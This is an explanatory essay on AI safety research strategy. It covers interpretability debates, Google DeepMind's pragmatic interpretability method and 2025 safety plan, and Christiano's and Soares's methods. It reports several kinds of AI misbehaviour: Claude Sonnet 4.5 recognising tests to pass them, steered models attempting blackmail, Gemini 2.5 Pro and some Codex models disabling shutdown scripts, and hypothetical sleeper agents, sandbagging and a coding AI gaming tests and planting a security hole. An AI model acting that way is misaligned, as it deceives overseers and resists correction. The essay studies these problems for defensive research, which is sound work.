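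The list would also be very hard to make. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, so each feature is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. Because of this overlap, called superposition, researchers cannot make the list by going through the neurons one at a time. They also had not agreed on what exactly a feature is.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied to Segerie, estimated how long a full explanation of a model would be. He assumed that human concepts could shorten a model's description by a factor of up to 1,000. A model with a trillion parameters would then need at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. He thought mechanistic interpretability probably had to succeed on roughly this scale to be useful, and that it was very far from doing so. When researchers replaced part of a model with their explanation of it, performance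 usually fell below that of a much smaller model, even though they had picked the parts easiest to explain. He was more hopeful about methods that start from a model's overall behaviour and work downwards.

Since then, researchers have made some progress on superposition with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Anthropic used them to find features in its Claude Sonnet model. Segerie had not expected them to work so well, but he pointed out that they captured only about 65 percent of the variation in the model's activity, and that Anthropic had not applied them to its larger model, Opus. He also doubted that the list would include everything that mattered. An autoencoder learns from the model's activity on a set of examples, so if the model behaves badly only in response to a secret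 trigger that is missing from those examples, the autoencoder may never find the corresponding feature.

In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob agreed that a complete neuron-level understanding was unlikely, but argued that it wasn't necessary. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations in its steel. He thought that the large-scale behaviour of networks might also be fairly separate from the small-scale details. Deception would be part of the large-scale behaviour, and perhaps only a few large-scale behaviours are active each time the model produces a word, so checking them could take little work.

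Vaintrob gave this story less than a 50 percent chance, and he offered it only to show that a blanket rejection of interpretability goes too far. The approach still helps with the jungle problem. An inspector before release has to find a plan that the model may not have formed yet, whereas a monitor that runs while people use the model might detect the plan as it starts to form. The monitor might only detect it very late, and somebody has to be ready to act on the alarm.

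### What Segerie withdrew

Around the start of 2025, Segerie went back over his post and gave each claim a rough probability of having been right. The main ones were these:

| Claim from 2023 | Chance he was right | His later comment |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability is not a good way to predict future systems | Over 90% | It still had not done so reliably |
| Reverse-engineering whole models is not a way forward | Over 90% | Little progress, mostly on toy models |
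| Safety research needs a more diverse mix | Over 90% | Some training programmes had diversified |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI could reduce risk more with other work | Over 90% | Safety policies and evaluations had done much more |
| A full list of features would not show that a model is safe | 70–90% | It was still unclear how to use such a list |
| Interpretability creates a false sense of control | 70–90% | People still overrated the results |
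| Its best use is to attract people to the field | 70–90% | Some doubts |
| Other methods do each job better | 30–70% | Basically right so far, but this could change |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | Too strong, though it was much easier without interpretability |
| One agenda has too many aims | 30–70% | Less important than he had thought |
| Listing all features is not feasible | 30–70% | Perhaps wrong |
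| Steering a model from the inside is just another kind of prompting | 30–70% | Overconfident |
| Successful interpretability would also boost capabilities | 10–30% | Probably wrong |
| Useful results would be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | Basically wrong |

He was grading his own work, and a range of 30 to 70 percent commits him to very little. Still, he most firmly abandoned his claims about capabilities and publication, which had been his main reasons for thinking interpretability might do more harm than good. He now thought it might be easier to use interpretability to delete capabilities than to add them. The claims he was surest of are mostly about priorities, and they support the view that interpretability had too large a share of the field's effort, but not that people should stop doing it.

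Some of the change came from results Segerie had not expected. Anthropic's researchers trained models called "sleeper agents" to misbehave, and found that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect when they were about to do so. Segerie found this very interesting, but wanted to know whether it would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He also mentioned the company Sieve, which claimed that steering a model with sparse autoencoders had beaten prompting and other standard methods on a practical task. He was not sure that this was more than a toy example.

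### One safeguard among several

Nanda's views have changed too. At the end of 2023, he still thought that his list basically held up, and that it was better to have several possible routes in mind than to plan backwards from one fragile theory. By 2025 he had given up one of the strongest claims for interpretability, that it was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards against powerful AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was still hopeful, and wrote that looking inside models might let people block all jailbreaks systematically.

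Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argued that no current line of research, including interpretability, would give highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, meaning something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Researchers can find evidence of deception in a model, but proving that there is none is extremely hard, and he did not know whether it would require understanding 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent. He thought people had been too strict with behavioural tests, whose flaws are well known, and too lenient with interpretability, whose problems are just as deep. His claim about current research did not cover the huge amount of research that AI systems might do themselves, because he did not feel able to predict what they would find.

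He still wanted interpretability as one layer among several. It tends to fail in different ways from tests of behaviour, so using both makes deception riskier for the model. One commenter supported this by arguing that companies train their models hard to sound friendly, so what a commercial model says about itself may be less trustworthy than its internal activity. This is close to Nanda's point in 2022 that models get no feedback on how they represent their thoughts. It holds only while developers keep interpretability tools out of training.

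Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, summarized Nanda's view as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. In late 2025 his team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to understand models completely.

A researcher who works on AI control agreed with most of Nanda's argument. But a company that finds a deceptive model may also have to convince other people that it is deceptive, and he doubted that evidence from the model's internals would do that. Shah's case for audits depends on such evidence being persuasive, because an audit gains time only if it convinces most of the people who were uncertain. A recording of the model doing something terrible would probably be more persuasive than a graph of its internal activity.

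## How Google DeepMind's interpretability team chooses its work

Nanda's 2022 longlist gave reasons for doing interpretability research in general. When his team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to understand models completely, it needed a way to decide which projects were worth doing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's method.

In a talk that month, Nanda described the choice as a series of filters. The team begins with everything that might help AGI go well. It keeps the problems that somebody has to solve along the way, then those that suit people with interpretability skills, and finally those that researchers can study on today's models. Much of what remains is not interpretability in the old sense. For example, the team is willing to use a model's internal signals to change its behaviour without explaining anything, or to investigate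 a strange incident by reading only what the model wrote.

### From a distant goal to a task for today

A project of this kind starts from a theory of change, such as catching a scheming AI system. The researchers then pick a North Star, which is an intermediate goal on the way to being ready for AGI, and a proxy task they can test on a current model.

The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved towards the North Star. If not, they need another task. For example, a group that wants to detect deception in future models might test its detector on transcripts in which a model writes "I should lie now". A perfect score should not convince the group that it has made progress, because a model that lies strategically would not write that down.

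The team gives several examples of goals and tasks, and most of the tasks have a known weakness.

| North Star | Proxy task | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop models from acting differently in tests | Take a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour | The fix might itself cause bad behaviour |
| Find hidden goals in powerful systems | Give a model a secret goal, then ask researchers who do not know the goal to find it | In one such exercise, a few of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so a good search could find the answer |
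| Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies that arise naturally, for instance when someone asks a model whether it faked its tests | Somebody first has to show that these really are lies |
| Control what a model learns from data with a misleading cue | Put the cue in every training example and stop the model from learning it, without changing the data | Enough training pressure will break any fix of this kind |

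Researchers can make a task harder to bring it closer to the future problem. For example, people may not be able to judge the output of a superhuman system, so a team could agree not to read the current model's answers and let only a weaker model see them. Sometimes no good task exists yet. Future models may reason in strings of numbers instead of words, and detecting deception in such reasoning would be extremely important. But the team finds this hard to study productively now because it is so unsure what those models will look like.

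Proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimise for it. The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks, for instance by trying new kinds of data, and to replace any task that no longer tracks progress toward the North Star.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's favourite example is from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

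The model can recognise text that a language model wrote, which rules out most easy ways of making the tests more realistic. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed the model's internal activity instead. They compared that activity on two prompts, one that implied a test and one that implied a conversation with a real user. The difference is a steering vector, a pattern that researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. When they subtracted it, the model was less likely to treat the tests as tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 percent.

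Neither figure measures how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with real users, because the tests are contrived and the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The result does show that the 0 percent measurement was not trustworthy, which a company needs to know before relying on such a measurement.

Another possible explanation for the 8 percent is that the vector contains something related to misalignment as well as to testing, so that subtracting it created the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The Google DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check for. One check would be to subtract the vector in ordinary conversations where the model has no reason to suspect a test. If the model behaves worse there too, the 8 percent is probably too high.

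This proxy task passes the team's own test quite easily. A future company will probably want to suppress test awareness in a much more capable model, and a method that fails on Sonnet 4.5 is unlikely to work there. Success on Sonnet 4.5 is weaker evidence about whether a method will work, because a more capable model might represent test awareness in a more complicated way. The team still thinks this is one of the best available ways to predict which methods will work.

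### What a year of sparse autoencoders taught the team

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping that the autoencoders' lists of features would provide a readable version of any internal signal. That would have made many other things easier.

The researchers measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce the model's activity while using only a few features at a time. They found designs that scored better, and the technique still worked on the largest models. But they could not say what it meant for a design to capture 75 percent of the variation in a model's activity instead of 65 percent. A perfect score was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable for any particular use. Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of the year.

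The researchers learned more once they tested what they could do with the tool. They had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They looked better in a study of classifiers for personal information, but still lost when the data were only in English. On Sonnet 4.5, autoencoders did not beat a simple steering vector, although the team says it would certainly have predicted in 2024 that they would help with that sort of problem.

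Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Using them or closely related methods, researchers discovered that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, extracted a hidden goal from a model, and saw signs that a model was planning ahead. The team concluded that autoencoders are powerful when researchers do not know what is going on inside a model, but that researchers who already have a concept in mind do better to collect examples of it and build a probe or a steering vector.

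That gives a more precise answer to Segerie's complaint that other methods do each job better than interpretability. He was right that other methods are better than autoencoders at detecting or changing a known concept, but probably wrong about discovering unknown ones. The team made autoencoders a lower priority because the results did not justify the effort the field was putting into them, and it doubts it could have confidently reached that conclusion from the technical scores alone. The results cover only the autoencoders available then, on a fairly small number of tasks, so they don't rule out a better version.

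### Focused and exploratory projects

The procedure described so far applies to focused projects, which start from a theory of change and keep it fairly stable throughout. Exploratory projects start from curiosity, and the team asks researchers to begin them in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable under several theories of change and resembles some important aspect of future systems. The team's examples include models that reason at length before answering, real incidents of deception or cheating, and the question of whether models have goals or beliefs.

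Researchers then explore freely for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks, or longer for slower experiments. Every few days, researchers stop to ask what the big idea is, and at the end they look for a proxy task that would show whether they have found anything real. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once but should then move on. The evidence also has to make sense to people outside interpretability. A change in how often a model attempts blackmail is better evidence than a claim that an internal feature "represents" awareness of being tested.

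In one exploratory project that the team supervised, two researchers compared a model before and after it was trained to reason. The two versions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to check its work. If the researchers wrote "Wait" for the original model, it could continue fairly well. They therefore guessed that the training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack, since it could already do so. To test this, they had the original model write the text and used the trained one only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The researchers came up with this task after they had the idea, which the team allows.

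The team does not count very small models, or models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, as robustly useful settings. It uses the deliberately flawed models to test specific methods, but thinks that open-ended exploration of them too often turns up quirks that will not generalise. One commenter argued that a current model artificially taught to recognise a particular trick might be a better proxy for future systems than an ordinary model, because future systems may know that they are being tested and actively resist. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the start of a confession and making the model finish the sentence, partly because current models are not looking out for this trick. The two sides eventually largely agreed that constructed models are useful for testing a narrow prediction and that real ones are better for exploring.

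The Sonnet 4.5 result fits the exploratory pattern better than the focused one. It began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They found that the model attempted blackmail more often. Trying to maximise the blackmail would have ruined the measurement. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

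The team answers that Lindsey's group of five has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it is likely to stumble on something interesting. Most researchers have neither advantage and need stricter rules. This is plausible, but it means that the best example of the method's success comes from people who follow only part of it.

### Theories of change and the research that follows from them

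The team published its views on which research areas to pursue in a separate post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, because it thought people could accept its method and still disagree with its choice of areas. Three theories of change stand out in the post.

- Explaining misbehaviour. If a model does something harmful, researchers should be able to establish whether it was scheming or confused.
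- Helping other safety work. Interpretability can fill gaps in other agendas, for example by suppressing test awareness or by showing what a safety technique really changed in a model.
- Preventing the worst actions. Companies will want useful work from models they do not fully trust, and cheap probes could raise the alarm when a model attempts something dangerous.

The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it chose theories of impact that can work with partial explanations. None of them requires a proof that a model is safe.

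The first theory shows best how the team gets from a theory to a research area. Imagine that a company catches a model putting a security hole into important monitoring code. If the model was scheming, the company should sound the alarm and fix the problem thoroughly. If it was confused, the company can apply a smaller fix without a panic. Working backwards from that decision, researchers need several things they don't yet have, and each one is a research area:

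1. They have to think of possible explanations, including ones nobody expected. This is a reason to keep improving tools for discovery, including autoencoders.
2. They have to test each explanation, for instance by changing one detail of the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes.
3. They have to follow long chains of thought. A model with about 50 layers can take around 100 computational steps in sequence to produce one token (a word or part of a word), but about 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. Most existing tools study one token at a time. A newer method restarts the model many times from just before and just after a sentence, and compares how often it reaches the right answer, to see how much that sentence mattered.
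4. They need practice on cases with a known answer, such as models that researchers have trained to keep a secret.
5. They may have to do all this often and quickly, so AI agents should take over some of the investigation.

The team tried an easier version of the problem on Gemini 2.5 Pro. While solving a series of math problems on a computer, the model learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with such an instruction, so confusion may not explain the behavior in every model.

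The team stopped there because the simple method had worked, and it recommends trying such methods first on every problem. But the case is awkward evidence for interpretability, since nobody had to look inside the model. The team accepts this and says its researchers contribute a habit of careful investigation as well as their tools. Real scheming would probably be harder to investigate, because the model might leave no evidence of it in its chain of thought.

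This theory also depends on people acting on the evidence. Evidence meant to justify something drastic, such as withdrawing a model, has to convince people who would rather not act. The team aims to build a strong case about one incident, which is easier than showing that a model would never misbehave. It admits that this approach doesn't cover a model that seems aligned but may be deceiving everyone, which auditing for deception was supposed to cover.

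### Whether the metric replaces understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this way of working draws researchers away from understanding models and into a competition where they are at a disadvantage. The post distinguishes learning something real about a model from improving a chosen number, such as the rate of deception. Improving a number is easier to show, so it gradually becomes the only progress that counts. Interpretability researchers also have the extra work of studying a model's internals, while competing against methods that take less work because they ignore them. The projects that survive are those that outperform these methods, which may not be those that taught researchers the most.

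The post's example is the NLA, a technique in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its inventors acknowledge that the describing model can report things that are absent from that activity, and that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a given description. A company could therefore read that its model was thinking about a test when the model was not. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding how the model works or to improving a metric.

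The Google DeepMind team had already given part of an answer, which is that a proxy task can measure understanding. Finding a model's secret goal is such a task, and so is testing any prediction that could turn out false. For example, if researchers claim that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, they can remove that direction and see whether the model stops refusing. Researchers could also turn the problem with NLAs into a proxy task by applying the technique to models whose secrets they know and counting the false descriptions.

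The sparse autoencoder work also weakens the objection. In 2024 the team was already optimising a metric from which it learned little about either usefulness or understanding, so dropping proxy tasks would not have freed curiosity-driven research from metrics.

It is harder to answer the objection that this approach tends to favor an insight that leads to a checkable result within a few weeks over one that might matter in ten years, whatever their real value. The team partly concedes this. Its members disagree about how much undirected science to do, and they want some of the field to keep doing it. But they think curiosity already attracts more people to it than its value justifies, so their argument is about what the next researcher should choose. They want work to have an impact within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five. Someone who expects AGI much later, or expects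 it to look nothing like a language model, has less reason to follow them. Richard Ngo's reply to the post objects to this whole style of reasoning about impact.

Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, agreed with the team's change of direction but thought it had treated Goodhart's law too briefly. He wrote that telling researchers to attack their own proxy tasks is good advice but does not tell them how to know when a task has stopped tracking its goal, which he called the central open problem in the framework. The Sonnet 4.5 tests illustrate this problem. Anthropic noticed that something was wrong because the score was suspiciously perfect, and it might not have noticed if the model had deliberately failed 3 percent of the tests.

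### Results by 2026

Some of the team's work has already reached Google's safety process. The team searched the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro for odd behaviour and found some awareness of tests and signs of what the team called frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". The model's safety report briefly discussed the investigation. The team says the search was much less productive before it had a North Star in mind, even a tentative one.

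The approach has also attracted people elsewhere. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. But when Amer made the case for it in April 2026, his main evidence was still the Sonnet 4.5 result, which Anthropic had produced before the team published its method. Only four months had passed since that publication, too short a time for much else to have appeared.

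The team also suggests judging some of this work more simply, by whether people who are not interpretability researchers use it on real systems. It adds that such use is weak evidence that a tool is useful if people adopt it because it looks impressive and never check whether it helps.

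## Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan and the worst-case alternative

Google DeepMind's interpretability team works backwards from one intermediate goal at a time. The company had already applied this kind of reasoning to its whole AGI safety effort in a plan published in April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). The first author, Rohin Shah, had urged researchers in 2021 to start from a threat model, and Nanda was a co-author. Shah and his colleagues call the plan a roadmap and acknowledge that many research problems remain open.

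The plan covers only severe harms, meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. Companies can release most technologies in stages and fix problems as they appear, but this doesn't work if the first problem is a catastrophe. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation. AI developers also have to prepare before they have clear evidence of the dangers, so some of their work will go into dangers that never appear or remedies that prove unworkable.

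Backchaining is meant to reduce that waste. For a whole programme, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Name the outcome to avoid.
2. Group the ways it could happen by the kind of remedy they need.
3. Set aside the groups that are much less likely, or that somebody else has to deal with.
4. Write down what you assume about how AI will develop.
5. For each remaining danger, work out what has to happen before anyone gets hurt, and look for a measure that would stop it.
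6. Turn each measure that does not work well enough yet into a research project.

Each project at the end depends on every earlier judgement, so one wrong assumption at step 4 can make many projects pointless.

### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of risk, mainly by who, if anyone, means to do harm.

- Misuse: a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure.
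- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it gives a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: the harm comes from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. For example, society might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that people lose control.

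This grouping splits up some familiar dangers, including loss of control, which many reports treat as a single risk. Preventing someone from deliberately setting an AI loose takes different measures from preventing an AI from escaping on its own.

The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They worry more about military uses, where competition could push governments to deploy a system despite the risks.

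Shah and colleagues also leave out structural risks, a much bigger category, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that an AI company cannot create by itself. Leaving them out is not a judgment that they are less dangerous. Shah and colleagues consider governance at least as important as their technical work, partly because a criminal whom one company blocks can switch to a less careful company's model.

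Work on the plan's two chosen areas, misuse and misalignment, may also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they think techniques without this effect are possible in principle. For example, a method that makes a model reliably pursue whatever goal its trainer chooses would also work for a thief who had stolen the model. Google DeepMind's plan includes measures against such theft, so its work on misalignment depends partly on its work on security. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robustness, AI control and especially good governance.

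### Five assumptions

Shah and colleagues state their assumptions explicitly and discuss at length what would happen if the first one in the table failed. The other entries in the last column follow from how they use each assumption.

| Assumption | What they do because of it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep building AI with today's general approach, which applies learning and search to huge amounts of computing and data | Study methods that train a model on judgements of its actions | If progress stalls, much of the research matters less, but so does the danger. If another approach replaces this one, many of the plans no longer fit |
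| AI will not stop improving at human level | Use AI to help people judge AI | People could judge most answers themselves, and would need help mainly with the volume |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030 | Prefer measures that developers can add to current systems at short notice | With decades to spare, slower and more fundamental research would deserve a larger share |
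| AI could automate research and so speed up its own progress | Prepare to give AI more of the safety work | Human researchers would have more time to keep up |
| General abilities grow fairly smoothly as computing, data and research effort grow | Test methods on each generation of models, and leave distant dangers for later | Tests on one generation might reveal little about the next |

The fourth assumption rests on economic models that give no firm answer. Their predictions depend largely on a ratio called r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, better software has the same effect as adding researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The best data come from computer chess, where one group of economists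 estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Their estimates for several other fields were mostly above 1, but the data were too thin to be sure. Shah and colleagues conclude only that a runaway acceleration is plausible enough to plan for.

The fifth assumption is about progress relative to research effort, not calendar time. If AI systems did ten years of research in one year, ten years' worth of progress in that year would not count as a jump. Developers would still have only a year to react, so Shah and colleagues want AI to speed up safety work too.

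They can also tolerate some real jumps in capability, provided these are rare, fairly small and limited to narrow skills. They searched for cases in which a larger model suddenly mastered a task and found that most gains were below 50 percentage points. A model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in only a few cases, and their two examples both involved at least roughly ten times as much training compute. This is reassuring about ordinary scaling but is weaker evidence about a new training method, and they do not entirely rule out that one could produce a jump.

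### From a threat to a list of projects

Among misalignment risks, Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, which is close to what other researchers call scheming. In their example, a company trains an AI to write code and rewards it for each change that goes into use. The company wants good code, but the AI learns to care about getting its changes accepted. It writes tests that are easy to pass. The developers come to trust it, so they give it more permissions and check it less. It then slips in a security hole that lets it put code into use without review.

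This requires three things. The reward must be flawed, which is very common. The model must turn what it learned into an unwanted long-term goal. Shah and colleagues are least sure about this step, rating it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and nobody had observed it when they wrote the plan. Finally, the model must be able to plan well enough to pretend, which they consider very likely as models improve.

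Each part of the plan addresses a different point in the story.

Amplified oversight deals with the flawed reward by using AI to help people judge an AI's work. In debate, for instance, two copies of a model look for faults in each other's answers. In the coding example, the second copy might tell a reviewer that the tests avoid the difficult cases. Researchers still need to learn whether this works when the model is more capable than the reviewer, and what to do if people's judgement is biased even on simple questions.

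Robust training deals with the unwanted goal. Even a good judge can only correct behaviour that occurs during training, so researchers search for situations in which the model misbehaves and train it on those. In the coding story, they might give the AI extra permissions in a simulation before granting them in reality. Projects include automating this search and finding better ways for a model to detect its own uncertainty.

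Planning is much of what makes models useful, so nobody proposes to stop them from doing it. DeepMind's plan therefore assumes that some misaligned models will get through and turns to AI control, which treats a model like an employee who might be working for someone else. DeepMind limits the model's access, and a monitor that uses little compute reads all its work and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. Researchers have to make the monitors accurate and check that a monitor would not help the model it is watching avoid detection.

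Interpretability supports several of these measures, for example by checking whether a model's explanation of its answer matches its actual reasoning. Other projects supply evidence for a safety case. The simplest safety case is that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues thought this would be enough for the models of early 2025, but might soon stop working. Developers could then argue that they would catch a misaligned model in time, or that its training gave it the right goal. The strongest argument would be that they understand the model well enough to certify it, which they are far from being able to do.

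Parts of the plan depend on different assumptions. If AI stopped at human level, amplified oversight would lose much of its purpose. If models never formed unwanted long-term goals, developers could relax many of the precautions against a model that plots for months, though robust training would still help with ordinary bad behaviour. Monitoring and access limits depend least on these assumptions because they are useful whatever causes a model to misbehave, and some of them also help against misuse.

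However, monitoring cannot replace the rest of the plan. Shah and colleagues expect earlier AI systems to do much of the work of aligning any superintelligence. An aligned model would try its best at this work, but a misaligned one might deliberately do it badly in ways that people would find hard to detect, even if monitoring kept it from causing a disaster.

### What the plan leaves for later

Shah and colleagues left for later two dangers that other researchers consider central, superintelligence and goal drift. In goal drift, a model reasons so powerfully after training that it forms new concepts and its goals change with them, which could undo any safety that training had given it. They thought goal drift was distant because models were still poor at learning new skills as they went along. Part of their evidence was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for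 AI.

That evidence has since weakened, because scores on the original ARC-AGI puzzles have risen sharply. Higher scores do not show that any model's goals have drifted. But the plan says this ability needs continued monitoring to notice when goal drift becomes more plausible, so by the plan's own standard there is reason to reassess it.

### Christiano's worst-case method

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes how he tries to make fewer assumptions, which would leave fewer to keep checking. He calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most proposals to prevent this depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. Christiano wanted a method that would work however those facts turned out and would be competitive, meaning developers would not lose much by using it.

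His method is to propose a training algorithm and also describe a plausible way it leads to disaster. His simplest example concerns human feedback, the idea behind RLHF.

The proposed AI sees the world through cameras and acts through motors. It learns to predict what the cameras will show after any action. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for the plan whose predicted video would get the highest rating.

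To break the proposal, Christiano supposes that the AI comes to understand the world better than the people who rate the videos. Some plans would then give it influence in ways people cannot see. It could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a fake scene. Since the AI searches for the best-looking video, it would choose the fake scene if that looked better than any real outcome.

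Christiano then adds detail to check whether the story is coherent. Perhaps the developers asked the AI to design a computing cluster. It chooses settings with a security flaw that nobody recognises and sends an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the tests that measure the cluster's speed. None of this contradicts anything Christiano knows about the world, so he rejects the algorithm. He thinks such a failure is pretty likely eventually, but he would reject the algorithm even if he thought it improbable.

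The story also gives a reason to try iterated amplification and debate, in which AI assistants could point out consequences of a plan that people cannot see. Christiano has a story in which these methods fail too. An AI might learn about events that no camera shows, such as which program is running on a computer, through a process too complex to split into pieces that an assistant could check. The assistants could not then warn anyone that the computer was part of a plot.

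Sometimes a story turns out to be impossible. Christiano once imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating individual atoms, then realised that the simulation would have to include the computer running it. A less extreme version of the story remained plausible. When every algorithm looks hopeless and he has no new ideas, he may also add an assumption about the world that rules out some of the stories.

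The process can end well by producing either a precise algorithm that nobody can break, which researchers should then build and test, or a general explanation of why alignment may be impossible, which would at least identify the hardest cases. He estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy that seemed to work.

Christiano thinks this high standard can make research easier in some ways, because thinking of one story in which a method fails is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and he can use very simple imaginary cases. But he gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experimental work would matter. He therefore wanted theoretical and experimental research to go on at the same time, and expected that even a very good algorithm would need far more practical work than theory.

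The weak point is deciding what counts as "plausible". Shah, who liked the general method, asked in a comment how Christiano could tell when a story was convincing enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until something proves it implausible, which he called a pretty low bar. Another commenter described a scale of standards. Under a typical-case standard, researchers try hard to find failures and are satisfied if failure no longer seems the most likely outcome. Under a worst-case standard, they continue until they cannot think of any plausible failure. Google DeepMind's plan is in between, since it requires more than likely success but relies on assumptions that Christiano would want to avoid.

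### Soares's test

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies a different test in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He believes that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but its good behaviour will not carry over in the same way. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it to how evolution shaped people to have children, yet people invented birth control once they had developed culture and technology.

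For each agenda, Soares asks whether achieving its aims would help keep an AI aimed at a chosen goal through that change. One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting. Soares replies that nobody knows how to build an AI that would keep pursuing even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, after its abilities had increased rapidly. Truth is harder to define than diamond, so he thinks the proposal assumes the hard part is already solved.

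Soares's test does not require an agenda to be promising. He approves of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that the world itself determines which concepts are useful, so people might learn to recognise the concepts in an alien mind. Soares doubts the key hypothesis and does not expect the work to succeed, but if it did, it would solve a big part of the problem he cares about.

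By his count, about three lines of research supported by MIRI addressed part of the central problem. He thought natural abstractions and a sufficiently ambitious form of interpretability might help too. Two others might make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved the central problem, and at least nine either assumed it away or tried to avoid it. He wrote most of his objections as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them.

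### When the tests disagree

A plan built on working assumptions favours the research most likely to help if those assumptions hold, while a worst-case test favours research that would help even if they fail. The two approaches differ most on methods that will probably work but depend on an unproven assumption, and on methods that work only up to a certain level of AI capability.

Amplified oversight is one of the main parts of Google DeepMind's plan, but Christiano's story about events off camera is enough to rule it out as a complete solution. Shah and colleagues accept that the method faces serious theoretical problems in the worst case. They think its users have enough advantages to oversee a system moderately more capable than themselves, even if the method would fail with a superintelligence.

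MIRI is known for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed agents work, and Soares credits several people MIRI supports with working on the real problem. Shah and colleagues call agent foundations a worthwhile long-term bet but leave it out of their main plan because it may not be ready in time. Soares himself thinks such work would take about a century at the pace of the previous decade.

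A hypothetical example shows how much timing matters. Suppose one method takes two years to develop and has an 80 percent chance of working. Another would always work if found, but it takes ten years to develop and researchers have only a 30 percent chance of finding it. If dangerous AI arrives in five years, only the first method can help. If it arrives in fifteen, the second can also succeed in 30 percent of the cases where the first fails, raising the overall chance of success from 80 to 86 percent. A company that may have only five years is right to start with the first method, but that does not justify everyone ignoring the second.

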